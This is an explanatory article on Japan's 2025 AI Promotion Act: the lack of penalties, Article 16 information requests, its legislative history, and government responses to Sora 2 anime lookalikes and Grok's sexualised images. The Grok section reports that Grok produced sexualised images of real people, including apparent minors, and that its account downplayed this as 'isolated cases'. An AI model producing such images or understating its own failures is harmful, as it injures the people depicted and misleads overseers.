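# The Liberal Democratic Party's proposal for penalties under Japan's AI law

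## Japan's AI law and what the government can do under it

In April 2026 a panel of the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), Japan's main ruling party, recommended that the government consider penalties for companies that ignore requests for information under Japan's 2025 AI law. Press reports such as Asia Today's *Japan ruling party seeks AI penalties over deepfakes, piracy* (2026) linked the proposal to deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of real people) and to foreign AI services whose output resembled Japanese anime characters. The government partly adopted the proposal on 27 November 2026, when it presented the outline of an amending bill. The bill would let it punish companies for disobeying its orders and would place new duties mainly on providers of the most advanced systems, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026). The government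 still has to finish the bill and submit it to the Diet, Japan's parliament, so as of December 2026 the 2025 law remains in force without any penalties.

### A law addressed to the state

That law is Act No. 53 of 2025, on promoting the development and use of AI, called the AI Promotion Act here. Japanese officials often shorten its name to "AI Act", which can be confused with the European Union's much stricter law. The Diet passed the Japanese law on 28 May 2025. The Cabinet Office, the ministry-level body that administers it, explains in *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（ＡＩ法）* that part of the law took effect on its promulgation on 4 June and the rest on 1 September. The September step mainly brought in the chapters on a national AI plan and on a headquarters to steer AI policy. Nearly all the provisions that bear on requests to companies have applied since 4 June.

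The law firm White & Case, in *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law*, calls the Act a "fundamental law", the Japanese term for a statute that sets policy and leaves detailed rules to later legislation. The bilingual text from the government's translation service, Japanese Law Translation's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律* (2025), fits that description. Its 28 articles are divided into four chapters on general provisions, basic measures, the national plan and the headquarters. Japanese regulatory statutes usually end with a chapter of penal provisions, but this Act has no such chapter and ends with an article leaving the remaining details of the headquarters to a Cabinet Order.

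Lawyers use "soft law" to mean guidelines, codes and requests that an authority cannot punish people for ignoring, and "hard law" to mean binding statutory duties that officials or courts can enforce. The AI Promotion Act is a statute, but its effect on companies is close to that of soft law. All seven articles in its chapter on basic measures begin with the words "the national government" and set out what the state is to do.

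Article 3(4), one of the Act's basic principles, covers misuse of AI. It requires "necessary measures", including transparency about how developers build AI and how people use it, on the grounds that AI research or use with wrongful aims or by inappropriate methods could encourage crime, leaks of personal information, copyright infringement and other harm to people's rights and interests. This is the Act's only mention of copyright, and the Act does not mention deepfakes by name. The paragraph gives the state a reason to take an interest in misuse but does not forbid anything, so whether an AI-generated copy of an anime character is lawful still depends on the Copyright Act.

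Article 7 covers anyone who intends to develop or provide products or services that use AI, and anyone else who intends to use AI in business. It exhorts these companies to "endeavor" to become more efficient through AI. They also "must cooperate" with national and local government measures, whereas universities and research institutes (Article 6) and ordinary citizens (Article 8) need only endeavor to cooperate. *日本の AI 法制* (One Asia Lawyers, 2026) counts Article 7 as in substance the only one of the law's 28 articles addressed to companies.

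The Act does not specify what cooperation involves. White & Case reads Article 7 as a duty to comply with any policies that national and local authorities make under Articles 4 and 5, but notes that there is no penalty for failing to do so. A duty to comply may be slightly too strong a reading, since the Japanese verb (協力する) means "cooperate" and a policy is not yet a rule. The Act also has no clause on its territorial reach. White & Case points out that it does not distinguish between onshore and offshore businesses, so Article 7 would apply to OpenAI or Google as it would to a firm in Osaka, though this does not ensure that foreign companies would comply.

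### Guidelines and a plan

Article 13 of the Act calls for guidelines in line with international norms. The AI Strategic Headquarters, which consists of the whole Cabinet under the prime minister, issued them on 19 December 2025. They recommend that organisations weigh risks by sector and use, involve the people affected, govern an AI system over its whole life and revise their arrangements as the technology changes. *Still no fines, still no mandates* (2026), by the law firm Clifford Chance, lists the more specific advice for businesses, which is to explain where training data and outputs come from, warn users about misuse, consider watermarks on AI-generated content, plan for failures, and show "appropriate consideration" to holders of intellectual property. Several of these points are directly relevant to the anime cases. The guidelines are not binding and do not define "appropriateness",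 but they expressly cover overseas companies that provide or use AI services in Japan.

Four days later, on 23 December 2025, the Cabinet adopted the first Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan under Article 18, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI Basic Plan* (2026). The plan has four policies: faster use of AI, stronger domestic development, leadership in AI governance, and the adaptation of society to AI. White & Case's breakdown of the draft AI budget for fiscal 2026 by policy gives a fair idea of their relative weight. Of 502.7 billion yen, 455.9 billion was for development, 43.8 billion for wider use, and 1.1 billion, about 0.2 per cent, for governance. The government must revise the plan at least once a year, and the Cabinet adopted a second one on 14 July 2026.

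### Article 16

The LDP panel wants penalties for companies that ignore "requests under Article 16", but Article 16 does not describe any such request.

The article, headed "Research and Study", directs the national government to collect information on AI trends in Japan and abroad, analyse cases in which wrongful or inappropriate development or use of AI has infringed people's rights and interests, consider countermeasures, and do other research that helps to promote AI. Based on the results, the government is then to give guidance, advice and information to research institutes, businesses and others, or take "other necessary measures".

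An information request belongs to the first task. When the Cabinet Office wants to analyse a case and a company holds the facts, it asks that company to explain or report something. This is a sensible way to carry out the duty, but the duty is the state's. Article 16 does not provide for such requests, so it does not specify who sends one, in what form or by what deadline, which documents the company must hand over, or how the company could object. Statutes that give a ministry investigative power typically allow the minister to require a report (報告徴収), often allow officials to enter premises, and set a fine for refusal or false answers. Article 16 contains no such powers or fines.

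Article 16 also restricts which cases the state may analyse to those in which an infringement "has occurred" (生じた in the Japanese text). The state may collect information on trends without meeting this condition, but "trends" does not easily cover questions to one company about one product. The point came up on 28 October 2026 at the first meeting of the Cabinet Office's working group on revising the Act. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026), which quotes the anonymised minutes, one opinion was that Article 16 presupposes an actual infringement, and that the group should consider whether the state could seek reports when there is only a risk of one. Another was that this voluntary way of gathering information works in some areas but not in others.

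A company that doesn't answer an Article 16 investigation faces no fine, order or court procedure under the Act. It might still be breaking the law, because under Article 7 it "must" cooperate with measures that the state carries out under Article 4, and nothing in the wording excludes an Article 16 investigation from those measures. But without a sanction for the breach, it makes little practical difference whether the request is called voluntary or compulsory.

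The working group's draft summary of 18 November 2026 mentions cases in which certain operators did not cooperate with an investigation under Article 16, as 日本時事新聞 reported in *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026). The draft does not identify the companies or the investigation, so it is hard to judge how serious these cases were, but they do show that the gap in the law has had practical effects. Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) that the state's authority under the law "is said to be weak".

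Under Article 25(1), the AI Strategic Headquarters may request documents, opinions and explanations from government agencies, local governments and other public bodies. Article 25(2) is the Act's nearest equivalent to an information request to private companies. Under it, the headquarters may ask them for "necessary cooperation" where it finds this "particularly necessary", but the clause does not list documents or explanations. It also uses a softer verb, 依頼する (to ask), where Article 25(1) uses 求める (to request or demand).

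### What pressure is left

A penalty must be based on a statute, so the Cabinet Office cannot create one by guideline, and the LDP panel's idea would require an amendment. Japanese law has two main kinds of fine. A criminal fine (罰金, *bakkin*) punishes an offence after prosecution and conviction, and leaves a criminal record. An administrative fine (過料, *karyō*) punishes a lapse, such as a missed filing, without treating it as a crime. For lapses under national statutes, a court normally sets the amount in a short non-criminal procedure. The trade publication MLex, in *Japan's ruling party proposes stronger AI oversight while promoting innovation* (2026), described the plan as the possible introduction of fines, but the panel wrote only of "penalties" and left the type of penalty open.

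Without either kind, the government can use administrative guidance (行政指導), which means requesting, advising or recommending that someone do something, or stop, without ordering it. The "guidance" and "advice" in Article 16 are examples. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1993, following guidance is voluntary, and officials may not treat anyone worse for declining it. Japanese companies still have practical reasons to comply, since they may later need a licence or a subsidy from the same ministry. This pressure is presumably weaker for a foreign AI developer with few dealings with the Japanese government.

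The Act has no clause on naming companies publicly, but Article 16 allows for "other necessary measures", whose scope nobody has defined. These could plausibly include a public statement that a named company had refused to explain itself. In *AI White Paper 2.0*, the policy document that contains the penalty proposal, the LDP panel likewise counts informing the public among the uses of Article 16. Clifford Chance recalls press reports, from the time the bill went to the Diet, that the measures might include public naming, but notes that the December 2025 guidelines do not mention it. The firm suggests that a business might prefer not to test the limits of "other necessary measures".

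Such pressure has had some effect. The same white paper reports that requests from the government or the LDP led foreign operators to make some improvements after their services produced lookalikes of famous Japanese content. The party is assessing its own efforts, so this deserves some caution, but the party was arguing for penalties and had little reason to exaggerate how well requests work without them.

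The government presented the AI Promotion Act as an addition to the Penal Code and the laws for particular industries, according to the Cabinet Office's summary in *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (2025), and those laws keep their own penalties whether or not the offender used AI. Copyright holders can sue, and in some cases people whose face or voice an AI system has copied can too. On 24 April 2026, an expert panel under the Justice Ministry agreed that publicity and portrait rights should protect voices, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Protect Celebrity Voices against AI Use* (2026). Jiji Press also reported that the ministry planned guidelines on what current law already makes illegal, and that the panel intended to discuss civil liability for AI-made naked images of actors and for AI audio in the voice of an anime character. The voluntary guidelines may also matter in court. Clifford Chance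 expects that a company's adherence to them would weigh in its directors' favour if an AI incident led to a dispute over whether they had done their duty.

These laws mostly deal with a harm once there is a victim and a suspect. They help a government less when it is still trying to learn what happened, or what a developer did to prevent it. In October 2026, a member of the working group made the related point that industry laws regulate AI close to where people use it and leave the development and testing of models without rules.

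### From a party recommendation to a bill

The AI/web3 Subcommittee of the LDP's Headquarters for the Promotion of a Digital Society made the April proposal. Its name is on the cover of the April overview of the Liberal Democratic Party of Japan's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026). It belongs to the party's Policy Research Council, which settles party policy. A text from such a panel normally goes up through the party and then to the prime minister or the responsible ministers as a recommendation. It has no legal force at that point, and the government may adopt all of it, part of it or none of it.

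If the government takes up the proposal, a ministry usually convenes experts and drafts a bill. The Cabinet Legislation Bureau, the government's legal reviewer, then checks the draft line by line. Before the bill goes to the Cabinet, the LDP reviews it in the party division for the subject, then in the Policy Research Council, and finally in the General Council, the party's standing decision-making body. The Cabinet then approves the bill and submits it to the Diet, where both houses vote on it.

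The AI Promotion Act itself took this route in about ten months. The Cabinet Office formed a study group in July 2024, and the group's interim report, AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会's *中間とりまとめ* (2025), came out on 4 February 2025. The Cabinet Office had already prepared an article-by-article explanation of the draft for the Bureau in January, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（仮称） 内閣法制局御説明資料* (2025). The reviewers checked the wording closely. In its 20 January reply to their comments, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（仮称） ご指摘事項とその対応について* (2025), the Cabinet Office had to explain why the draft referred in one place to measures "for" promoting AI and in another to measures "concerning" it.

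Article 2 of the Act's supplementary provisions also requires the government to review how the law is working, in light of international trends and other changes, and to take any measures it finds necessary, which could include amending the Act. Unusually, the article sets no deadline, so the government can start a review when it likes and cannot be held to a date. The working group of autumn 2026 operates under this clause.

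A party recommendation like the one of April 2026 does not legally bind the government. It has considerable political weight, because the party also leads the Cabinet and can hold up a bill it dislikes. But the panel asked only that the Cabinet Office "examine" penalties, and a study that ended in a decision against them would have satisfied that request. The party's earlier experience is another reason not to expect too much. According to *AI White Paper 2.0*, a draft "Responsible AI Promotion Basic Act" by members of an LDP working group became the foundation of the 2025 law. The party's plans at that stage included requiring safety reports from the operators of especially important AI systems. The Act that the Diet passed has no such requirement, and in 2026 the party was still asking the Cabinet Office to look into one.

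## Why the law was passed without penalties, 2023 to 2025

The 2025 law might have been much stricter. In February 2024, members of an LDP working group drafted a law with inspections, financial penalties and criminal punishment for developers of the most powerful AI models. Two months later, the party asked the government for binding rules on the riskiest models. But by November 2024, the Cabinet Office was preparing a bill with no penalties.

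### The white papers and the 2024 draft

The LDP took up AI policy soon after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and its AI project team published a first white paper in April 2023. That paper called for a new national strategy, a central body to steer AI policy, stronger domestic development and a study of legal regulation, according to its successor, the LDP's *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024* (2024). The party had some reason to be pleased with the results, and described the 2023 paper as the "Big Bang" of AI in Japan. Within weeks of its publication, the government set up the AI Strategy Council, a panel of outside experts. Japan, which chaired the G7 that year, also launched the Hiroshima AI Process, through which the G7 agreed principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Each country could decide whether to enforce these by law, and Japan chose voluntary guidelines for business.

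The 2024 white paper, dated 11 April, set the aim of making Japan "the world's most AI-friendly country" (世界一AIフレンドリーな国), meaning the one that understands AI best and where AI is easiest to develop and use. The project team argued that regulation was compatible with this aim because rules could encourage development and use by making people feel safe. It preferred voluntary guidelines for most purposes because it feared that a rigid system would lag behind the technology, but it asked the government to create a minimum legal framework for AI models with extremely large risks. For the framework's content, it pointed to a draft law it had discussed on 16 February.

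Keiji Tonomura, Atsushi Okada, Naoto Ikegai and colleagues (2024), four lawyers and a professor, set out that draft in *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案*. They provisionally called it a basic act on promoting responsible AI and justified it with two scenarios. In the first, a company from a country outside the Hiroshima AI Process offers a service in Japan that runs on a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time. The Japanese government cannot find out how the model works, what data the company trained it on or how well the company protects it. In the second, a large American developer voluntarily shares information with Japan in normal times. When something goes wrong, it deals first with American and European regulators, who have legal powers, and the Japanese government gets the facts later and in less detail. The second scenario resembles the trouble the government later had with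 its investigations under Article 16.

Under the draft, the government would designate developers of foundation models (large models that others can build on) above a certain scale or with certain purposes. Each designated developer would have to set up internal arrangements to:

- test AI for safety in especially risky areas, both in-house and with outsiders;
- share information about risks with other companies and the government;
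- invest in cybersecurity to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training;
- have third parties find and report vulnerabilities;
- notify users when they are dealing with generative AI;
- publish what its AI can and cannot do;
- promote research into the risks of AI to society.

The drafters took these duties from the voluntary commitments that fifteen companies had made in the United States. They left out an eighth commitment, on developing AI to solve social problems. The statute would set out the duties only in general terms, and companies or industry bodies would work out the details in standards and codes of conduct.

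Designated developers would report regularly on their compliance, either to the state or to a third party such as the AI Safety Institute, which the government had just founded. The government would review the reports, publish its assessment and, in some cases, ask for corrections. Officials could demand a report from a developer or inspect its premises if it neglected its duties or if an incident occurred. A developer that broke its reporting duty or disobeyed an order would face criminal penalties or a surcharge (課徴金, *kachōkin*), a payment that an agency can order without a criminal trial.

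So the draft contained the investigative powers that Article 16 lacks. But it left the hardest questions open, including the size of the payments, which breaches would be crimes, how to measure a model's scale and whether the law would cover only models used in services in Japan. A penalty is easier to agree on before anyone has named an amount, so the party's support for the draft is weak evidence that it would have accepted any particular fine. The draft was also narrower than the AI Promotion Act because it covered only designated developers. It would probably not have covered a small image generator built on someone else's model, or a person posting deepfakes.

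### The expert panel settles on cooperation

The study group that the Cabinet Office formed in July 2024 had first-hand knowledge of the stricter approach. Tonomura and Ikegai were members, and Okada sat on the AI Strategy Council, to which the group belonged. The group's conclusions were nevertheless much milder, and the Cabinet Office seems to have settled the outline of the bill before the group published any of them. In a November 2024 briefing for the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, the Cabinet Office described a bill consisting of basic principles, measures for the state to carry out, a strategy and a headquarters. The bill's list of contents has no penal provisions between the headquarters and the supplementary provisions.

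The group's draft report followed on 26 December. It is available in English as the AI Strategic Council / AI Institutional Study Group's *Interim Report (Tentative)*. The experts acknowledged that penalties make rules easier to enforce because they let public bodies use coercion. But they thought that penalties might hold back the field, and that legislators would need time to define their scope, since rules that affect citizens' rights have to be clear. Guidelines can change quickly but may depend on companies' willingness to follow them. The experts also argued that even a law without restrictions could have some effect on domestic and overseas companies by clearly stating their duties and responsibilities. The AI Promotion Act later took this middle course.

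The experts' most specific argument was that Japanese companies were so conscious of compliance that new rules might make them hesitate unnecessarily to develop or launch products. The report therefore recommended respecting companies' autonomy and limiting legal regulation to cases where "voluntary efforts by business operators cannot be expected". By that test, proof that companies were ignoring the government would be a reason to consider penalties.

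For most risks, the experts wanted ministries to use existing laws first. The data protection authority had already warned companies in June 2023 about handling personal information in generative AI, and a government copyright subcommittee had presented how it interpreted copyright law for AI in March 2024. The same approach applied to medical devices, self-driving cars and infrastructure. The government was to consider a new law only if new risks emerged that existing laws could not handle.

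The experts did see a need for new law on gathering information. They wanted the government to collect information on the safety and transparency of AI models that many people use every day. They also wanted it to investigate the cause, give guidance and inform the public when a serious problem infringed people's rights or was likely to. Because this work would need companies' help, the experts recommended a legal basis for seeking their cooperation. The English translation is inconsistent on whether the government could "ask for" this cooperation or "require" it. The Act is narrower than the experts' plan because Article 16 doesn't cover infringements that are likely but haven't happened.

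In the report, the experts insisted that foreign companies should follow the same rules as Japanese ones. Many of the generative AI services used in Japan came from abroad, and a law that exempted their providers would put domestic competitors at a disadvantage. The experts suggested that the rules expressly include overseas companies, which the Act does not do. They admitted that distance could make cooperation hard to get, and proposed sending requests through a company's branch or representative in Japan, but did not suggest what to do if a company had neither.

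The study group and the council approved the draft at a half-hour meeting on the day it was published. The Japan Times reported that Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba attended and told the government to present a bill promptly. The minutes, *AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024), record some disagreement among unnamed members. One wanted strict legislation against AI-driven consumer fraud. Another thought Japan should discuss binding rules only industry by industry, for risks that existing laws and guidelines could not cover. Yutaka Matsuo, the University of Tokyo professor who chaired both bodies, thought the plan went beyond a simple choice between hard and soft law, partly because the government would have some power to investigate, though this somewhat overstated what became Article 16.

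### What the public and companies asked for

The government consulted the public from 27 December 2024 to 23 January 2025 and received 4,557 comments. The Cabinet Office counted 4,217 from individuals and 340 from 38 companies and organisations. The individual comments came from 1,868 people, and the most frequent subject, with 975 comments, was the choice between law and guidelines. Because these people chose to take part, their comments show which objections were common among critics but do not measure public opinion.

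Many of these people thought existing laws and guidelines were inadequate and wanted a law with penalties. They also asked for compulsory disclosure of training data, and for rules such as mandatory watermarks to prevent deepfake defamation and child pornography. Some complained that the government should have included owners of training data among the panel's members and witnesses.

Rights holders had more specific requests. The Recording Industry Association of Japan wanted developers to keep records of the works they used in training, and a quick procedure for interested parties to obtain this information. It also asked for compulsory labels on AI-generated content. The Japan Newspaper Publishers and Editors Association wanted stronger copyright protection and a duty to disclose training data. NAFCA, an association for anime and film culture, asked for mandatory watermarks and objected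 that Japan was offering up its citizens' rights while other countries were regulating to protect theirs. A fine for ignoring the government would not have satisfied most of these requests, since the record companies, for example, wanted the information themselves.

The Japan Association of New Economy, a business lobby, made the most direct case against penalties, arguing that they could discourage innovation and research and that the law should work through duties and responsibilities instead. Foreign technology companies were more worried about government requests for information. Amazon wanted these requests to relate closely to a specific risk and cover only the minimum necessary, and it urged caution about demands for training data. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed requirements to disclose information that might include trade secrets or endanger privacy or security.

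But businesses did not all agree. The accounting software company Yayoi had no objection to giving the government powers of investigation in certain cases, as long as it used compulsion only where the effects on people's lives, bodies or property were serious. SoftBank, the telecoms company, feared that some foreign firms would weigh the risk of penalties against their profits and move into legal grey areas, and it asked for consistent rules at home and abroad. JEITA, the electronics industry association, criticised the experts' premise about compliance. Foreign companies provided much of the generative AI used in Japan, it pointed out, so the habits of Japanese companies were not necessarily the right starting point. (It added that many foreign companies had higher ethical standards than Japanese ones.)

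JEITA had found the weakest part of the experts' reasoning. Excessive caution among Japanese companies would be a reason to be careful with new duties, but it does not help the government get an answer from a company abroad. The experts had also treated all penalties alike. A fine for refusing to explain an incident would affect product development much less than a fine for releasing a risky product, which could well make companies hesitate to launch one.

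The government made some changes in response, adding that its future guidelines would cover ways to reduce inappropriate outputs, disclosure of an AI system's risks, and support for appropriate transparency about training data. It also added examples of how the Penal Code and other statutes already dealt with misuse of AI. It told people who wanted penalties that the report left room to consider regulating AI that could seriously harm basic rights. According to the minutes, *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025), the secretariat told the experts on 4 February 2025 that none of the changes altered the substance.

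At the same meeting Masaaki Taira, the digital minister, said the aim of making Japan an AI-friendly country was unshakeable. An unnamed expert argued that innovation and regulation do not always conflict, and that when they do, the state's duty to protect life, property and rights can outweigh innovation in the short term. The experts approved the final report without objection.

The 2024 draft argued that Europe, the United States and China were all moving towards binding law while Japan relied on guidelines. Its American example was an executive order of October 2023, but Microsoft pointed out in the consultation that the US government had revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The revocation weakened the case for a stricter law, but it cannot explain the Cabinet Office's choice, which was already visible in November 2024.

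### The government's grounds for the bill

The government submitted the bill on 28 February 2025. Shinnosuke Fukuoka, a lawyer who had sat on the study group, gives the chronology in *AI新法を読み解く* (2025) and summarises the official reasons as Japan's delay in developing and using AI and growing public anxiety about it. On the first point, the government's one-page summary of the bill put private investment in AI in Japan at about 0.7 billion dollars in 2023, the twelfth-highest figure in the world. The American figure was about 67.2 billion. The summary also compared use and opinion in four countries:

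| | Japan | United States | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals using generative AI | 9% | 46% | 35% | 56% |
| Companies using generative AI at work | 47% | 85% | 73% | 84% |
| People who think current rules and laws make AI safe to use | 13% | 30% | 39% | 74% |
| People who think AI needs regulation | 77% | 67% | 65% | 56% |

The usage figures come from the communications ministry's 2024 white paper, and the opinion figures come from a 2023 survey by the accounting firm KPMG.

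The 77 per cent demand for regulation was cited in support of a law that regulates little because, as the AI Institutional Study Group had explained, safety and security matter for promoting the use of AI. A law that reassured people could therefore help with both problems. One person in the consultation explained the low figures differently, saying that the Japanese used AI little because they knew it was unreliable.

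The survey question was about regulation in general, so the 77 per cent cannot be counted as support for penalties. The finding that only 13 per cent considered existing laws sufficient is harder to reconcile with the government's approach, which relied mainly on those laws.

### What the Diet committees asked for

The Cabinet Committee in each house examined the bill and attached a supplementary resolution (附帯決議), a list of requests about how the government should apply the law. Such resolutions are not legally binding, but ministers customarily promise to respect them. The House of Representatives committee adopted fifteen points on 24 April 2025. The committee in the House of Councillors, the upper house, adopted twenty on 27 May, the day before the law passed.

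Both committees singled out deepfake pornography, especially when it uses images of children. They asked for strict enforcement of existing laws, protection of victims and stronger requests to website operators to delete illegal material. The upper house committee also wanted the government to make it easier for victims to file criminal complaints and to educate the public. These measures deal with the people who make or host the images. Neither committee proposed a duty for the companies whose AI tools produce them, though the upper house committee separately asked the government to encourage businesses to prevent inappropriate outputs. Both committees recognised that their measures might not be enough, and told the government to study how to make them more effective and act on the results.

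The committees asked the government to consider new legislation on intellectual property and publicity rights where necessary, in light of what other countries were doing. The upper house committee added that the government should take particular care to protect rights holders. Both committees also asked the government to consider regulation proportionate to the risk if new dangers emerged that existing laws and guidelines could not handle.

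The committees addressed the lack of penalties most directly in their points about companies that refuse to cooperate. The lower house committee first asked the government to respect trade secrets and not to demand too much work or disclosure from companies under investigation. It then told the government to study "effective measures" against companies that did not respond to guidance or advice on matters that could pose serious risks, and to take whatever steps the study showed to be necessary. The upper house committee made a similar request that expressly mentioned foreign companies, and it also called for closer international cooperation.

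Neither committee used the word "penalty" (罰則) or set a deadline for the study. "Effective measures" could also mean publishing a company's name or working through a foreign regulator, so the resolutions did not commit the government to fines. They do show that, even before the law took effect, both committees had doubts about a system that depended on companies' cooperation.

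## Anime copies and deepfakes test the law, October 2025 to April 2026

OpenAI released its video generator Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, four weeks after the last parts of the AI Promotion Act took effect. Within a week, the Cabinet Office asked the company to prevent copyright infringement. By mid-February 2026, the government had taken up two more cases, one over sexualised images from Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, and one over Seedance 2.0, a video generator from TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance.

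### Sora 2

Sora 2 makes high-definition video with sound from a written prompt. Users were soon sharing clips that resembled *Dragon Ball*, *Bleach* and *Spirited Away*, according to The Decoder's *Japan warns OpenAI over Sora 2 after AI-generated anime videos*. Briefly's *Japan asks OpenAI to keep Sora 2's hands off anime IP* also mentions clips of Nintendo characters, including Pikachu storming the beaches of Normandy and police pulling Mario over for his driving.

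On Monday 6 October, the Cabinet Office asked OpenAI to avoid anything that could constitute copyright infringement. Minoru Kiuchi, then the minister for intellectual property strategy, disclosed the request four days later, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Urges OpenAI to Address Copyright Issues* (2025). Engadget's *Japan asks OpenAI not to infringe on 'irreplaceable' manga and anime content* quotes him calling anime and manga "irreplaceable treasures". The request came from the Cabinet Office's intellectual property secretariat, which is separate from the office that runs the AI Promotion Act, and press accounts do not describe it as a step under Article 16.

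Akihisa Shiozaki, an LDP lawmaker and lawyer, suggested using Article 16 of the Act to demand disclosure from OpenAI (Busby, 2025, *Japan sends warning to OpenAI over Sora 2 anime videos*). According to heise online's *Japan admonishes OpenAI for copyright infringement in AI-generated anime videos*, the government could have asked about Sora 2's basic specifications, its filters and how OpenAI handled deletion requests.

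On 3 October, three days before the Japanese request, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on his blog that rights holders would get more control over the generation of their characters. heise online found no public reply from OpenAI to the Japanese government. OpenAI may have replied privately, because Kiuchi's statement of 10 October covered the company's plans. Digital Policy Alert's *Minister of State for Intellectual Property Strategy released statement on OpenAI's Sora2* (2025) lists these plans as an opt-out system for rights holders, more transparency about training data and stronger content filters.

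An opt-out system lets a company use a work until its owner objects, which Japanese rights holders found unacceptable. On 27 October, three weeks after the government's request, OpenAI received a written request from the Content Overseas Distribution Association (CODA), which fights piracy of Japanese films, anime, games and books abroad. CODA (2025) stated that a large portion of Sora 2's output closely resembled Japanese content, but gave no figures. It asked OpenAI to stop training on its members' works without permission and to respond sincerely to their claims.

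### Copyright in training and in output

CODA complained both about copying works to train a model and about producing videos that resemble them. Japanese copyright law treats these acts separately.

Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act, in force since 2019, lets anyone use a work without permission if the purpose is not to "enjoy" the thoughts or sentiments expressed in it. Watching an anime episode counts as enjoyment, but computing statistics from a million frames is data analysis, which the article lists as an example of a permitted use. AI training usually falls under this exception, even when a company does it for profit. However, the use must not go beyond what is necessary, and it must not unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests, given the nature of the work and how the developer uses it.

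In March 2024, the government's copyright subcommittee took the view that Article 30-4 does not protect training that is partly meant to make a model reproduce the creative expression of particular works. If a model often produces lookalikes of works in its training data, this can be evidence of such a purpose but not proof. The subcommittee's opinion does not bind the courts.

CODA takes a similar view of training. It argues that copying during training may infringe copyright where a model's outputs reproduce specific works, as it believes Sora 2's did. It also says that Japanese law usually requires permission in advance, which is true for most uses of a work but leaves out Article 30-4. Japanese owners face another difficulty because copyright law generally applies where the copying happens. A company that trained its model on servers in the United States or China could argue that Japanese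 law does not cover the training.

Article 30-4 does not excuse an infringing output. For outputs, courts apply the same two tests as they would to a drawing by a human:

- *Similarity*: someone looking at the new work must be able to perceive the essential expressive features of the old one. A shared idea, genre or style is not enough.
- *Reliance*: the new work must be based on the old one. Two artists who independently arrive at the same design do not infringe each other's copyright.

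Suppose that someone in Osaka makes a clip like the Normandy one by typing "Pikachu runs up a beach under fire, 1944" into Sora 2. Copyright does not protect a character as an abstract idea, so the owners would have to compare the clip with particular pictures from the Pokémon games or the anime. If the animal in the clip has the same black-tipped ears, red cheeks and lightning-shaped tail, the two are similar despite the new setting. A yellow rodent of a different design that also gives electric shocks would share only the idea. Reliance is easy to show because the user named the character.

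The user may not have infringed copyright at this point, because the law allows copying for private use at home. Uploading the clip to a social network can infringe, because the owner has the exclusive right to transmit the work to the public. Parody would be a weak defence, since Japan has no general exception for parody or fair use.

Now suppose the user had never heard of Pokémon and typed only "cute yellow electric mouse". According to the subcommittee, reliance would normally exist if the developer had trained the model on pictures of Pikachu, but not otherwise. Rights holders usually don't know whether the developer did, which is one reason they care about disclosure of training data. They often don't need it, though, because a court can infer reliance from a very close resemblance to a famous character.

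Whether OpenAI would also be liable for the clip is less clear. The infringer is normally the person who enters the prompt. The subcommittee thought that the provider could also be responsible if its service frequently produced infringing material, or if it knew of a high risk and did nothing. Effective filters would count in its favour. In 2024, China's Guangzhou Internet Court ordered the operator of an AI service to pay 10,000 yuan over generated pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero.

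### Grok

The second case, which concerned real people, began in late December 2025, when users of Musk's social network X started asking Grok in public replies to undress people in photographs that others had posted. The non-profit AI Forensics collected about 20,000 images that Grok generated on X between 25 December and 1 January, without selecting for any type of content. AI Forensics reported in *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) that 53 per cent of the images showed people in minimal clothing, and that 81 per cent of those people were women. Two per cent of the images, or roughly 400, showed people who appeared to be under 18, including some who looked younger than five. The sample covers X as a whole, so it does not indicate how many victims were in Japan.

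On 2 January, a post from Grok's account admitted lapses in safeguards but described images of minors in minimal clothing as "isolated cases", according to Reuters' *Grok says safeguard lapses led to images of 'minors in minimal clothing'* (2026). The AI Forensics figures make that description hard to believe, although they do not show how many of the apparent minors were in minimal clothing.

Kimi Onoda, the minister for AI strategy, announced on 16 January that the Cabinet Office had asked X Corp to make immediate improvements. The office also asked the company to report how it planned to deal with the problem, according to a Kyodo News story in Bernama's *Japan Calls on X to Take Measures Against AI-Generated Sexualised Images* (2026). It sent X written questions about its safeguards as well, according to Invezz's *X faces fresh Japan scrutiny as Grok deepfake concerns spread worldwide*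 (2026), which cites Bloomberg.

This request was more closely connected to the AI Promotion Act. It came from the part of the Cabinet Office that oversees AI legislation, and Kyodo reported that the government might issue guidance based on the Act if X made no improvement. Such guidance would have been no more binding than the request. Onoda said the government would consider all options, including legal measures.

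X had not replied by the time she spoke, Kaneko (2026) reported for Reuters in *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images*. But xAI had already announced, late on 14 January, that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. It also blocked users in places "where it's illegal" from generating images of people in such clothing, without naming the places. Nobody has published the date of the Cabinet Office's request, so it is impossible to tell whether xAI had received it before making these changes. The company had stronger reasons to hurry, since Malaysia and Indonesia had temporarily blocked Grok, and Britain and Canada were investigating.

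### What the law covers when images are sexual

The second of xAI's changes depended on local law. In Japan it is often unclear whether a sexualised fake is illegal, because no national statute deals specifically with sexual deepfakes. Police and victims have to rely on laws written for other purposes.

For images of adults, the main criminal provision is Article 175 of the Penal Code, which punishes distributing obscene material or displaying it publicly. It protects public morals rather than the person in the picture, so prosecutors don't need to show that she objected. In practice, it applies to explicit images. A fake that puts a colleague in a bikini is humiliating but almost certainly not obscene, and much of what Grok produced was like this. The article also does not punish someone who makes an obscene fake and keeps it to himself.

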